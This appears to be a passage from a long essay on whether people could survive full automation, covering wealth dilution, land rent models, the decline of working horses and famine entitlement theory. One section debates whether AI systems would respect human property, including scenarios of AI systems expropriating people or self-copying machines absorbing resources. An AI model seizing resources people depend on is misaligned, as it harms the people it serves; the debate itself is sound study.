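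Their main remedy relies on people already owning some of the scarce resources. If the law stopped people from transferring these to AI entities, they could go on using them however high prices rose, in a kind of human "reservation". Without such a law, many would sell, because people may be less patient than AI entities and because AI entities could earn more from the same land and so offer a higher price. Since energy can be used only once, people would need permanent rights to a continuing supply. Alternatively, people could receive an income that rises with the price of land and energy.

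That adjustment is essential because, in the example of the three households, a fixed income that just covered a family's land rent at the start would cover about 1/63 of it by the end. A ban on sales would also have to include very long leases, which are much the same as sales. The ban would help only people who already owned land, unless the government first gave some to everyone else.

### Being outgrown by other owners

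In the past, capital became less profitable as it accumulated, because there were too few workers to use it, and this limited how far rich owners could pull ahead. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this limit, so almost everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved most and invested for growth. Rich investors also have better access to private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A family that spent its savings could almost never recover, because it could not earn them back by working.

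Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a contrasting prediction that everyone will get equally good investment advice from AI and earn the same return, so today's shares of wealth will freeze. They would freeze only if people also saved at the same rate, because a household that lives on its dividends falls behind one that reinvests them.

New owners could also dilute the shares of everyone who started with capital. Millidge argues that even if existing owners captured 99% of new value in each round of growth, the remaining 1% would compound until newcomers, including AI agents with their own capital, owned most of the economy. Index funds would not prevent this, because most growth in an economic revolution comes from firms too new to be in the index.

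How much dilution matters depends on what people need to buy. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and an owner's wealth grows by half with each doubling. The owner becomes 58 times richer but has less than 6% of their original share of the economy. For anything that machines can make more of, the increase in wealth is what matters. But if land prices have kept pace with output, the owner can afford less than 6% as much land as before. Dilution therefore threatens survival only through things in fixed supply. Millidge expects people to live much better for a long time while their share shrinks.

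A similar loss could happen to a whole country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI and pays about an eighth of its output in licence fees to foreign owners, who invest their surplus in local companies. Foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fees rise as automation advances. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that it makes no difference to people in the country whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI. Wossnig's simulation can therefore also be read as a rough picture of people losing ownership to machines, although its percentages depend heavily on the assumed fees.

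### When cheap goods do not bring access

Cheap manufactured goods would leave people more money for food and housing, but they would leave other buyers more money too. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this raises the price of something in fixed supply, such as land. In the model, people divide their wealth between an automated good, land and everything else. If they value land and everything else equally,

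total land rent = total resources − total spending on the automated good

Suppose resources are 100 and people spend 40 on the automated good, leaving 60 as land rent. Machines then become ten times as productive, and the good's price falls by 90%. If people buy two and a half times as much, they spend only 10 on it, and rent rises to 90. If they buy ten times as much, they still spend 40, and rent stays at 60. If they buy more than that, rent falls. So automation makes land more expensive only when people have nearly enough machine-made goods and shift their spending to things machines can't make.

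Song reserves the word "abundance" for the case in which total spending on the automated good shrinks towards zero. In this model, that is also when land rent is highest. How much land a household can use then depends on its share of purchasing power and its share of land ownership:

share of land used = ½ × share of purchasing power + ½ × share of land owned

The weights are equal because people in this example value land and everything else equally. A household with average purchasing power but no land gets half an average plot. A household with no purchasing power and no land gets no plot, however cheap the automated good becomes. The model has no subsistence level, so the formula does not show whether half a plot is enough to live on. The model also leaves out AI buyers, who would compete for the same land.

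Shares in computing hardware might be a poor substitute for land. Song shows that a fixed stock of compute can lose almost all its rental value as each chip does more, and that it keeps that value only if there is a hard limit on how much computing the economy can do.

Food falls between the automated good and land, since growing it takes both machines and scarce inputs. In the lecture, Korinek argued that wages will probably fall faster than energy prices, and that much of what keeps people alive, including food, takes a lot of energy to produce. Owners of land or energy supplies would be protected if wages fell behind energy and food prices. The risk is limited for now because natural resources earn a small share of income. Trammell and Patel think the share could stay small for a long time, but expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

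### Would anyone respect human title?

All these calculations assume that owners keep what they legally own. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists this among the unstated assumptions of Trammell and Patel's forecast.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that powerful AI systems would have selfish reasons to leave human property alone. Assadi compares their position to that of the other 49 American states, which could change the law to confiscate Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth and would win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because every other owner would fear being next and investment would collapse. AI systems that owned property and traded with one another would have the same reason to respect people's property rights, even if people produced nothing.

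Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, objected in the episode *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that the AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that each AI system can expect better ones to make it obsolete, which would put it in the same position as people. Filan suggested that engineers might be able to keep upgrading AI systems in ways that would not work on people, so that the systems might never become obsolete.

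Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. They add that AI systems might be able to inspect one another's minds, and so would not need to judge each other's trustworthiness by how they treated people. Assadi doubts that AI systems could do this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Assadi also notes that Amazon does not rob ice-cream sellers, although it is far better organised than they are.

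The ice-cream seller, however, has the same courts and police as Amazon. Assadi accepts that the argument works only if many AI systems join the human economy gradually, and concedes that the colonisation of Tasmania is a plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the colonisers. If one system gained overwhelming power, it would have no other owners to reassure. Other owners' fear of being next also protects people better against total seizure than against smaller losses. A rule that let AI firms buy farmland compulsorily at last year's price would hardly alarm other owners, but could still leave a family without food.

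People might also keep legal title to their property but lose its value. Millidge points out that shareholders already have much less information than managers and little practical control over them, and both problems would get worse if AI systems ran the companies. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably identify the machines that copy themselves too fast, prices fail to direct resources properly. Machines could then absorb resources that people nominally own, without any theft.

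The same dangers could come from people who own AI systems. Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for human labour, and that ordinary people might keep some power because they could cause destruction. A commenter on their essay replied that biological weapons mainly endanger people rather than machines, and that a state run on machines would have good reason to keep a dangerous population small or confined.

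Secure property rights would not support a household that owns nothing. They could even leave it worse off, if the norm that protects other people's property also made it harder to tax AI owners' income to support that household. The Nordic countries, which Assadi cites for their very secure property rights, also have generous welfare states, so the two can coexist, but those welfare states depend on taxpayers who work.

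## What happened to working horses

Working horses are the best-known example of a living workforce that machines replaced. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people with them as early as 1966. In 1983 he wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish", just as the role of horses had. Later writers shortened this to the slogan *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, which is the title of Edwards (2026).

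In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief used horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises every year, even as horses become less worth keeping. Output per worker could likewise rise while workers lost economic value. But Leontief did not think people had to share the horse's fate, because they "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". He recommended a shorter working week and income support.

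Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more pessimistic lesson in another part of their book's online supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* They argue that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that a superintelligent AI would probably not care about people even a little. They describe the horse's fate as a "catastrophic collapse in population and massive upsurge in death". The population did collapse, but for most of that decline there is little sign that deaths surged.

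### A long rise and a fast fall

Early machines increased the demand for horses. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. According to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses also became more expensive. *Horse drawn society* (2008) reports that one railway company paid £54 17s for a horse in 1872, up from £44 10s for the same type five years earlier.

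The table below combines U.S. census figures from USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), *The Horse And His Master Part 2* for 1890, and Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) for later years. The last column divides the human population by the number of animals.

| Year | Horses and mules, mainly on farms (millions) | People per animal |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
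| 1890 | 17.6 | 3.6 |
| 1900 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| 1910 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 6.5 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 58 |

The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how tractors spread. That was about six times the 1840 figure, mostly because the human population had also grown about sixfold while the number of animals per person stayed roughly the same. By 1910 the number per person had begun to fall, although the total was still rising.

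Towns gave up their horses first. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of horses away from farms fell from 3.2 million to 1.7 million, while the number on farms hardly changed. Farmers took longer because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. A model that could do this went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940, 53% of farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor but neither horses nor mules. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. By 1960, the number of farm horses and mules was almost 90% below its peak.

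Britain followed a similar course. England and Wales had 1.31 million farm horses in 1900, 1.16 million in 1925 and 0.36 million in 1951, according to figures the agriculture minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1951). The number fell from one for every 25 people to one for every 120. *Changes through the ages* (Austen, 2024) estimates that the United Kingdom had more than three million horses of all kinds in late Victorian times and has well under a million now.

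American numbers later partly recovered, because people wanted horses for riding and sport. Kilby cites an industry survey that found 9.2 million in 2003, about a third of the earlier peak, although a government survey had found only 5.3 million equines in 1999. The recovery may have stalled since then. Stable Management reports census counts of 4.0 million horses and ponies on farms in 2007 and 3.6 million in 2012.

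### Fewer foals, then more slaughter

American farmers reduced the number of horses mainly by breeding fewer. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 sold for less than half the 1915 price. When a grown horse sells for less than it costs to raise a colt to age three, a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy one than to breed one. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10% drop in the ratio of this price to this cost reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by about 7–9%. By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million horse and mule colts needed each year to keep numbers steady.

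That shortfall is large enough to explain the decline at the time without any rise in deaths. If 1.3 million animals died each year and only 650,000 were born, numbers would fall by 650,000 a year. Between 1925 and 1930 they fell by about 640,000 a year. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

More than half of the decline from the 1918 peak had happened by 1940, before slaughter became important. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940, equal to 6% of that year's net fall in numbers. From 1948 to 1958, the average was about 40%. Slaughter made up a smaller share of all deaths than these percentages suggest, because births offset some of the deaths, though the figures leave out plants without federal inspection.

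In England and Wales, breeding also fell before the total number of horses did. Between 1900 and 1925, foals on farms dropped by 61%, from 115,400 to 44,900, while all farm horses dropped by only 11%. By 1951 there were just 8,600 foals. Yudkowsky and Soares's "upsurge in death" fits Britain after the Second World War better than America between the wars. Godwin (1948) wrote in *Horse Trade* that a horse had become "most valuable dead". The Spectator's *Horseflesh* (1953) reports that British slaughter rose from 17,000 horses in 1938 to 86,000 in 1948, when other meat was scarce.

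Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* cites a much larger figure from the Blue Cross, a charity, which said that 719,500 farm horses were slaughtered between 1939 and 1952. The charity also estimated that Britain had lost 1.5 million horses in 14 years. That is more than the whole British horse population in 1935, which the Ashburton Guardian (1935) put at 1.26 million, so both of the charity's figures may be too high.

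Neither way of reducing the herd was neglect. Many owners fed their old horses until they died, and others had theirs killed.

### Cheaper feed did not save them

Horses lost their work on farms even though their food became cheaper. A farm horse needed the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and farm horses and mules together consumed the output of about 22% of harvested American cropland. As tractors replaced them, that land could grow other things, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But a horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and a lot of the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that tractors saved 760 million hours of animal care in 1944.

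So cheap food would not guarantee that a person's work covered the cost of living. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, argues that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to face similar incentives to take resources that people need. However, the horse's history does not show the kind of competition in Barnett's wage model, because tractors ran on fuel and freed farmland. AI could make land and energy more expensive, and in that respect people could be worse off than horses were.

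### The economists' reply

Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that human labour is much harder to eliminate from an economy than horse labour was. Demand for it would reach zero only if no dollar spent went to a person anywhere in the supply chain. When machines make one product cheaper, buyers spend the savings on something else, which may involve human work. Horses had no growing sector like services to move into. Most American consumer spending went on goods in 1929, but about two-thirds now goes on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers.

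In Albrecht's example, AI takes over 85% of the economy. If people spend the other 15% on things like elder care and live performance, and at least 30% of that spending pays for human labour, workers still receive at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30). Albrecht acknowledges Trammell's objection that AI could keep inventing products that draw spending away from human services. Original Coca-Cola, for example, once had half the soda market but fell below a fifth as new drinks multiplied.

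Demand for horse labour never fell to zero, so zero demand is too strict a test for human labour. Csorba reports that about 85% of the horses and mules on American farms still did some fieldwork in 1956, but that two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days that year. The remaining work was nowhere near enough to support the old population.

Albrecht's 4.5% could likewise be plenty or far too little. Workers now receive about 60% of American income, so the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold for a 4.5% share to match their present total. If it only doubled, they would earn 85% less than they do today. Albrecht expects the economy to grow as labour's share falls, but does not specify by how much in this example. It also leaves open whether the remaining pay would be spread widely or go to a few performers and surgeons.

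Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that horses lost out because engines were nearly perfect substitutes for them. A perfect substitute can do all the same tasks and replaces the same number of workers in each. Tabarrok claims that an engine was about 100 times better than a horse at everything. An AI worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, so people could specialise in economics and produce more alongside it.

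The history of the tractor contradicts that claim. For decades tractors were good at ploughing but poor at other farm work, which is why so many farms kept horses as well. Horses lost that other work once engineers designed tractors that could do it. Present differences between people and AI could disappear in the same way. Even if they lasted, work in which people had a relative advantage might not pay enough to live on, as in the earlier translator example. Tabarrok accepts that human-like robots could threaten wages if they were fairly expensive and added little to economic growth, but considers this unlikely.

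Tabarrok also argues that technology will make people more productive, while horses could not use it. This is partly wrong, since a horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. But a horse could not learn to drive a tractor, while people have repeatedly moved into new kinds of work. That ability helps people during partial automation, but it would help much less under full automation, when machines could do the new work too.

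Edwards reports that in January 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts expected AI to displace 6–7% of jobs and raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. They assumed that AI could automate a quarter of working hours, so their forecast does not apply to full automation.

### What people have that horses lacked

Horses were property and owned nothing. Their owners took everything the horses earned beyond the cost of their upkeep, so the horses had no savings when the work ended. In a passage quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee call the ability to own capital a critical difference between people and horses. They add that ownership is very uneven. A person with no property is closer to the horse's position, but can still legally receive a gift, a pension or a share in a company.

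A horse also could not trade on its own account by looking for a better employer or offering to work for less feed. The horse market had some of the same effect. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South, where low horse prices helped delay mechanisation. People can move, retrain and work for one another. If the owners of machines stopped hiring, people could still grow food and build houses for each other, provided they had land and materials.

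For population, the most important difference between horses and people is who controls their reproduction. In 1920 American farms had more than eight million geldings (castrated males) and only about 129,000 stallions. Farmers decided how many foals to breed, and falling prices gave them a reason to breed fewer. No employer has that power over free people. Human births could still fall because of poverty or personal choice, but a fall in the value of labour would not reduce them in the way it reduced foals.

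Horses could not vote or organise, so they relied on people to speak for them. An American trade group, the Horse Association of America, campaigned against tractors. In Britain the MP Peter Freeman asked the government to license horses and stop owners from having them destroyed without permission. The minister replied that such control was neither "necessary or desirable" (Hansard, 1951). People can demand protection for themselves through elections, strikes and protests, although strikes lose much of their force when nobody needs the strikers' work.

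Affection helped horses. Olmstead and Rhode report that many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, which slowed the decline. But these farmers were attached to particular horses and did not breed replacements for all of them. Public sentiment protected horses even less. The MP Derick Heathcoat Amory told the Commons that most British people regarded the horse as "a friend and a comrade" (Hansard, 1950), when tens of thousands a year were going to slaughter. People without work would have stronger ties than horses did to those with resources, who might be their children, neighbours or fellow citizens. But those ties might give them no protection in the world Yudkowsky and Soares describe, where AI systems hold the resources.

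The history of working horses is good evidence that demand for a living worker can collapse even after machines have increased it for a century. A long record of rising employment therefore offers little reassurance about full automation. But horse numbers followed demand for their work because owners controlled their breeding, feed and slaughter. People control their own births and can own property and vote, so the horses' history does not show that people would die out once nobody needed their labour.

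## Famines in which food was available

People can own property and vote, as horses never could, but many have still starved when their work lost its value. Sen (1981) argued in *Poverty and Famines* that this can happen while shops are full. A food shortage is only one possible cause of starvation. Sen's best-known case is Bengal in 1943, though economists and historians still disagree about how much food Bengal had.

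### When an endowment cannot buy enough food

Sen's theory starts with a person's endowment, x, which includes the ability to work. Prices, the jobs on offer, taxes and welfare rules determine what the person can turn that endowment into. Sen writes E(x) for the set of all the combinations of goods within reach, and F for the set of combinations that contain enough food. A person without charity then starves when the two sets have nothing in common:

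E(x) ∩ F = ∅

If prices are fixed and the person can sell everything in the endowment, they starve when it would sell for less than the cheapest adequate diet costs.

E(x) includes only what a person can get legally and by right. Unemployment benefit counts, but gifts and stolen food do not, even though they may keep someone alive.

Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, identifies four ways in which people can lose their entitlement to food. They can lose part of their endowment, produce less with it, get less for it in exchange, or lose a transfer such as a state benefit. Suppose a labourer's family needs 50 kg of rice a month and has no other income:

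| Situation | Days worked | Daily wage (rupees) | Rice price (rupees per kg) | Rice the wages buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 100 kg |
| The labourer is ill | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 40 kg |
| Rice price quadruples, wages rise by a quarter | 25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 31 kg |
| Nobody is hiring | 0 | none | 0.25 | 0 kg |

Illness reduces the labourer's endowment, because the labourer can do less work. When the price of rice quadruples, the labourer works as hard as before and earns more money, but the family starves because a day's work buys less than half the rice it used to. When nobody is hiring, Sen points out, a labourer without social security has no entitlement from labour at all, even if they are as fit and skilled as before.

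Someone who grows 60 kg of rice a month on family land can eat whatever happens to rice prices or the job market, unless the crop fails. Sen calls this "trade-independent security" and notes that most people in modern societies lack it. Even a share-cropper, who owns no land but receives part of the harvest, is safer than a labourer paid in money when food prices jump.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal, now divided between India and Bangladesh, was a province of British India with about 60 million people. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 cut off a source of imported rice. That October a cyclone struck the west of the province, and floods and a fungal disease then damaged the main winter crop. The official inquiry concluded that the famine's primary cause was a serious shortage of rice.

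Sen used the inquiry's own figures to argue against this. The rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Sen then added wheat, allowed for population growth and left out extra imports that arrived late in the year. On that basis, food per person was still about 7% higher than in 1941.

Prices changed far more than the estimated supply. Wholesale rice in Calcutta rose from 13–14 rupees per maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Farm records from near Bolpur, in western Bengal, show that between December 1941 and May 1943 an unskilled man's daily wage rose by 35% while the price of rice more than quintupled, so he could buy only a quarter as much rice with a day's pay. By the summer, a barber could buy less than a fifth as much rice as before with the price of a haircut.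 Hungry people also stopped buying fish, milk and craft goods, which ruined some of the sellers.

Sen describes this as a "boom famine". The government was spending heavily on the war and printing money to pay for much of it. Soldiers, construction workers and employees of war industries had more to spend, and they bid up the price of rice. Farmers and traders then held back stocks because they expected prices to keep rising. Agricultural labourers mostly had no share in the boom, so the price rises it caused made them poorer.

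The authorities protected workers they needed. About a year before the worst of the famine, they began working with employers in Calcutta to guarantee food for industrial workers. This and similar schemes for public employees eventually covered more than a million workers and their dependants. Farm labourers were plentiful and got no such guarantee. Huge numbers of them died, fell ill or left in search of food during 1943, yet at the end of that year Bengal harvested what Sen calls the largest rice crop in its history. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that being needed protects people.

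A survey of villages across Bengal found large differences in how many families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944:

| Main occupation | Families that became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Agricultural labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and share-cropping | 1.3% |

Fishermen lost part of their endowment, their boats, as well as exchange value. In 1942 the authorities had cleared much of the province of boats that could carry more than ten people, so that Japanese forces could not use them if they invaded. The figure for transport workers is based on a small sample.

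The table measures destitution, but evidence on deaths by occupation is more limited. In five villages in the badly affected district of Faridpur, a researcher found that the famine had "wiped off" 40% of agricultural labourers' families, compared with 6% of peasant and share-cropper families. Sen also concludes that agricultural labourers were by far the largest group among the dead.

Estimates of total deaths range from the official inquiry's 1.5 million to 3.5 million in Siegel's *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (2018). Sen puts the number at about 3 million, and History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* puts it at over 2 million. Nobody can settle the figure, partly because the village watchmen who reported deaths were themselves dying or leaving for better-paid work. The total also depends on how many later deaths are included. Starvation was worst in the summer and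 autumn of 1943, but the death rate peaked that December, as cholera, malaria and smallpox spread among weakened people. Sen's theory explains who went hungry, but it does not predict how many of them would die of disease.

### The dispute over Bengal's food supply

Peter Bowbrick, an agricultural economist, considers Sen's account arithmetically impossible, because no group could have eaten so much extra food that millions of others starved. The strength of this objection depends on how many people went hungry. If a tenth of the population had lost two-thirds of its food while total supply stayed the same, everyone else would have had to eat or store about 7% more, which is conceivable. If a third had lost half its food, the others would have had to take 25% more. Better-off Bengalis ate less rice than average, according to Bowbrick, so they are unlikely to have eaten that much extra, and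 most of it would have had to be in storage.

Officials looked for those stores and found little. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, describes two searches. In June 1943, local committees and thirty thousand temporary workers took stock of the food in the countryside. In August, 2,850 officers inspected homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The rural search found a little over 300,000 tons, and the Bengal government regarded nearly all of it as ordinary stock rather than surplus. The city had enough for about a month. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 involved rice.

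Ó Gráda gives two further reasons to doubt that large hoards existed. If traders had been holding them, their sales after the good harvest of late 1943 should have pushed prices down further than they fell. Also, many of the 1.7 million land transfers in 1943 were forced sales by smallholders who needed cash for food. That many farmers would hardly have needed to buy rice if the harvest had been normal.

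Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage, but that its exact size can't be known. One leading merchant put it at a million tons, or about a ninth of normal output. Even a normal crop provided less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or equivalent, so there was little to spare. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime, and mostly blames the British war cabinet, which would not divert enough ships to bring grain. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that from the point of view of the war, Winston Churchill might be right that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks".

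The geography of the famine partly supports Sen. Western Bengal lost the largest share of its crop, but Ó Gráda reports that nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east. Eastern districts normally had to bring in rice, and black-market prices rose much higher there than in the west. Across 24 districts, the size of the fall in farm output did not explain the rise in deaths.

Bowbrick's larger worry is about policy. He distinguishes three degrees of shortage:

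- In the first, fair rationing would give everyone a barely adequate diet.
- In the second, rationing would leave everyone hungry, but most people would survive until the next harvest.
- In the third, people will starve unless food comes from outside.

Bowbrick considers Sen's theory more likely to cause famines than to cure them, because a government that wrongly blames a famine on distribution may fail to import food, and millions may die. Wrongly assuming a shortage does less harm, since the imports waste some money but still help the hungry.

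Each side of the debate says that British officials in 1943 made the same mistake as the other side. Sen argues that the officials were roughly right about the total amount of food but "disastrously wrong" in their theory of famines. They compared a small estimated shortage with India's whole grain crop and saw no cause for alarm. Bowbrick (2022), in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)*, replies that officials ignored supply because they preferred to believe there was enough. Ó Gráda's account supports Bowbrick on this point. It describes the war cabinet blaming hoarding when it refused to send more than token shipments.

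Osmani defends Sen's theory without relying on the Bengal figures. In Osmani's reading, a fall in food supply can cause a famine, but famines can also happen without one. Total supply is therefore not the best thing to study, because a total cannot show why labourers starve while farmers eat. Osmani also argues that imports can still help when distribution is to blame, and compares the opposite view to thinking that the only way to help earthquake victims is to undo the earthquake. Sen wrote that relief requires a large public supply of food whatever caused the famine.

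In this defence, Osmani accepts that "entitlement failure" defines a famine and does not explain it. If nearly every famine is an entitlement failure by definition, calling a famine by that name does not establish its cause. The theory shows where to look for causes, but it cannot predict that a particular loss of wages will lead to starvation.

The Bengal famine is good evidence that when food becomes scarce or expensive, what people have to exchange largely determines who starves. It is much weaker evidence for the broader claim in Sen's *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981) that famines often occur without any significant decline in food per person. Osmani finds one critic's reconstruction of the Bengal figures, which shows a larger fall in food supply than Sen found, nearly convincing. Osmani also reports that later studies of the Ethiopian famine of 1972–74 found a larger fall than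 Sen did.

That narrower claim is also more relevant to full automation. If AI firms grew rich enough to outbid farmers for land and energy, food output could fall. Food would then be scarce at the same time as people lost purchasing power, and those without wages would go hungry first.

### Ireland and the recovery of populations

The Irish famine of 1845–52 began when potato blight, a plant disease, destroyed part of the potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. At the time, about three million people ate little but potatoes. Ireland kept exporting grain. The historian Austin Bourke estimated that it exported 284,000 tons in 1846 and imported 197,000. In 1847 it exported 146,000 tons and imported 889,000. The exported grain could have replaced only a small part of the lost potatoes, but it might have saved lives in the winter of 1846–47, before most of the imports arrived.

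Sen regards food exports from a starving region as a normal result of the market. When people in the region lose their income, buyers elsewhere can outbid them for the food grown there, so traders may ship it out without wishing anyone harm.

Many survivors then lost their land under the relief rules. From June 1847, under an amendment proposed by the MP William Gregory, a tenant who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the rest to get public relief. In Sen's terms, a family had to surrender part of its endowment to receive a transfer. Relief might feed the family that winter, but without the land it could not grow its own food after the blight passed.

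Landlords had to pay the local tax for poor relief on any holding valued at £4 or less, so they lost money on tenants who could not pay rent. This gave them a financial reason to evict the poorest tenants. The police recorded almost 250,000 people as permanently evicted between 1849 and 1854, but kept no such count in the earlier years of the famine.

About a million people died and at least another million emigrated. Ireland's population fell from 8.2 million in the 1841 census to 6.6 million in 1851 and 4.5 million in 1901, 45% fewer than before the famine. The later decline was caused by emigration rather than hunger. More than four million people left between 1850 and the First World War, attracted by higher wages abroad and often helped by relatives who had already gone. Those who stayed married late or not at all, partly because farmers now passed their land to one heir instead of dividing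 it. Couples who did marry still had large families, and births generally exceeded deaths.

Ireland does not meet the earlier definition of population collapse, because its population fell by slightly less than half and emigration accounts for most of the decline. But it shows that a famine can start a decline that lasts for generations if the survivors lose their land and have somewhere else to go. Under full automation, most people who lost their wages would have no country with better-paid work to move to.

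Populations usually recover quickly from famines, according to simulations of population size and age structure by Watkins and Menken (1985) in *Famines in Historical Perspective*. They found that famines would have had to be much more frequent and severe than those on record to hold back long-run growth. Famines disproportionately kill young children and old people, so most adults of childbearing age survive. Births fall during the crisis but rise again afterwards.

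The Bengal famine killed three million people, about 5% of the population. A population growing 1% a year would replace that loss in about five years. Sen quotes a census growth rate of 0.46% a year for West Bengal in the 1940s, which the famine itself had lowered. Even at that rate, recovery would take about eleven years.

These results are reassuring about a single famine, but they assume that survivors can support themselves again. Bengal's labourers had work at the next harvest. If machines had permanently taken over that work, birth and death rates would have returned to normal only if someone else had fed the labourers.

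### Neglect or deliberate starvation

Sen's theory is about people who starve while everyone else obeys the law. Sen accepted that it works badly when people take food by force. His example was China in 1925, where troops retreating from southern Szechwan took all the pack animals they could find, loaded with grain, and the soldiers who replaced them seized what was left. But Sen thought most recent famines had happened under law and order.

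Alex de Waal, a British researcher on famine, disagrees about the modern cases. In *Mass Starvation* (2018), de Waal argues that the verb "starve" should mean something people do to other people. Deaths in great famines fell steeply in the late twentieth century as trade, medicine and emergency aid improved. De Waal attributes most of the remaining mass starvation to political and military decisions, such as sieges, blockades and the destruction of farms and markets.

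Events in Gaza fit this description. In March 2025 Israel began a blockade that stopped all supplies from entering the territory for about eleven weeks. In August the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed hunger monitor, confirmed famine in and around Gaza City. More than half a million people across the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic hunger. Israel rejected the finding and denied that it was starving civilians. After a ceasefire in October let in more food, the IPC reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine. It warned that renewed fighting and a halt to supplies could put the whole territory at risk of famine again by April 2026.

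In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, besieged the city of El Fasher for about eighteen months before capturing it in October 2025. The following month the IPC confirmed famine there and in Kadugli, another town cut off by fighting. In February 2026 it warned that malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more areas of Darfur, Um Baru and Kernoi, where many people from El Fasher had fled.

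These deaths are poor evidence that indifference alone kills people on a large scale. In both places, aid agencies had food and wanted to deliver it, but armed forces kept much of it out. If de Waal is right about the general pattern, people who lose their income today usually get enough help to survive unless somebody obstructs it. This help depends on outsiders continuing to fund aid, which many governments have recently cut.

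Ethiopia came closer to pure neglect in 1973. Sen describes how hungry people in the province of Wollo lined the main road and stopped cars to ask for food, while the government played down the famine. Large-scale foreign aid arrived only after the worst was over. Between 50,000 and 200,000 people died in that famine and a second one further south. The emperor, Haile Selassie, told an interviewer that "those who don't work starve". The government still used some force, as police turned back about 1,500 farmers marching to the capital.

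Bengal is just as hard to classify. No one set out to kill farm labourers, but officials took away fishermen's boats, the war cabinet refused to provide ships, and the provincial government never declared a famine, which would have obliged it to organise relief. According to Sen, people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting under ordinary property law.

Large-scale neglect probably requires force, because starving people will usually take food if they can reach it. A government or company that let people starve would have to guard its farms, warehouses and power stations. In Bengal and Ethiopia, this took soldiers and policemen, who could in principle have refused, but a government or company with automated security would not need them.

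### People whose labour has no buyer

Under full automation, the labourer for whom there is no job could become the normal case. If wages are zero, a household survives without charity only if

income from property + legal transfers ≥ cost of an adequate diet

Food the household grows for itself reduces the cost on the right-hand side. A household without property depends entirely on the transfers for its food, even in an economy that produces far more food than people can eat.

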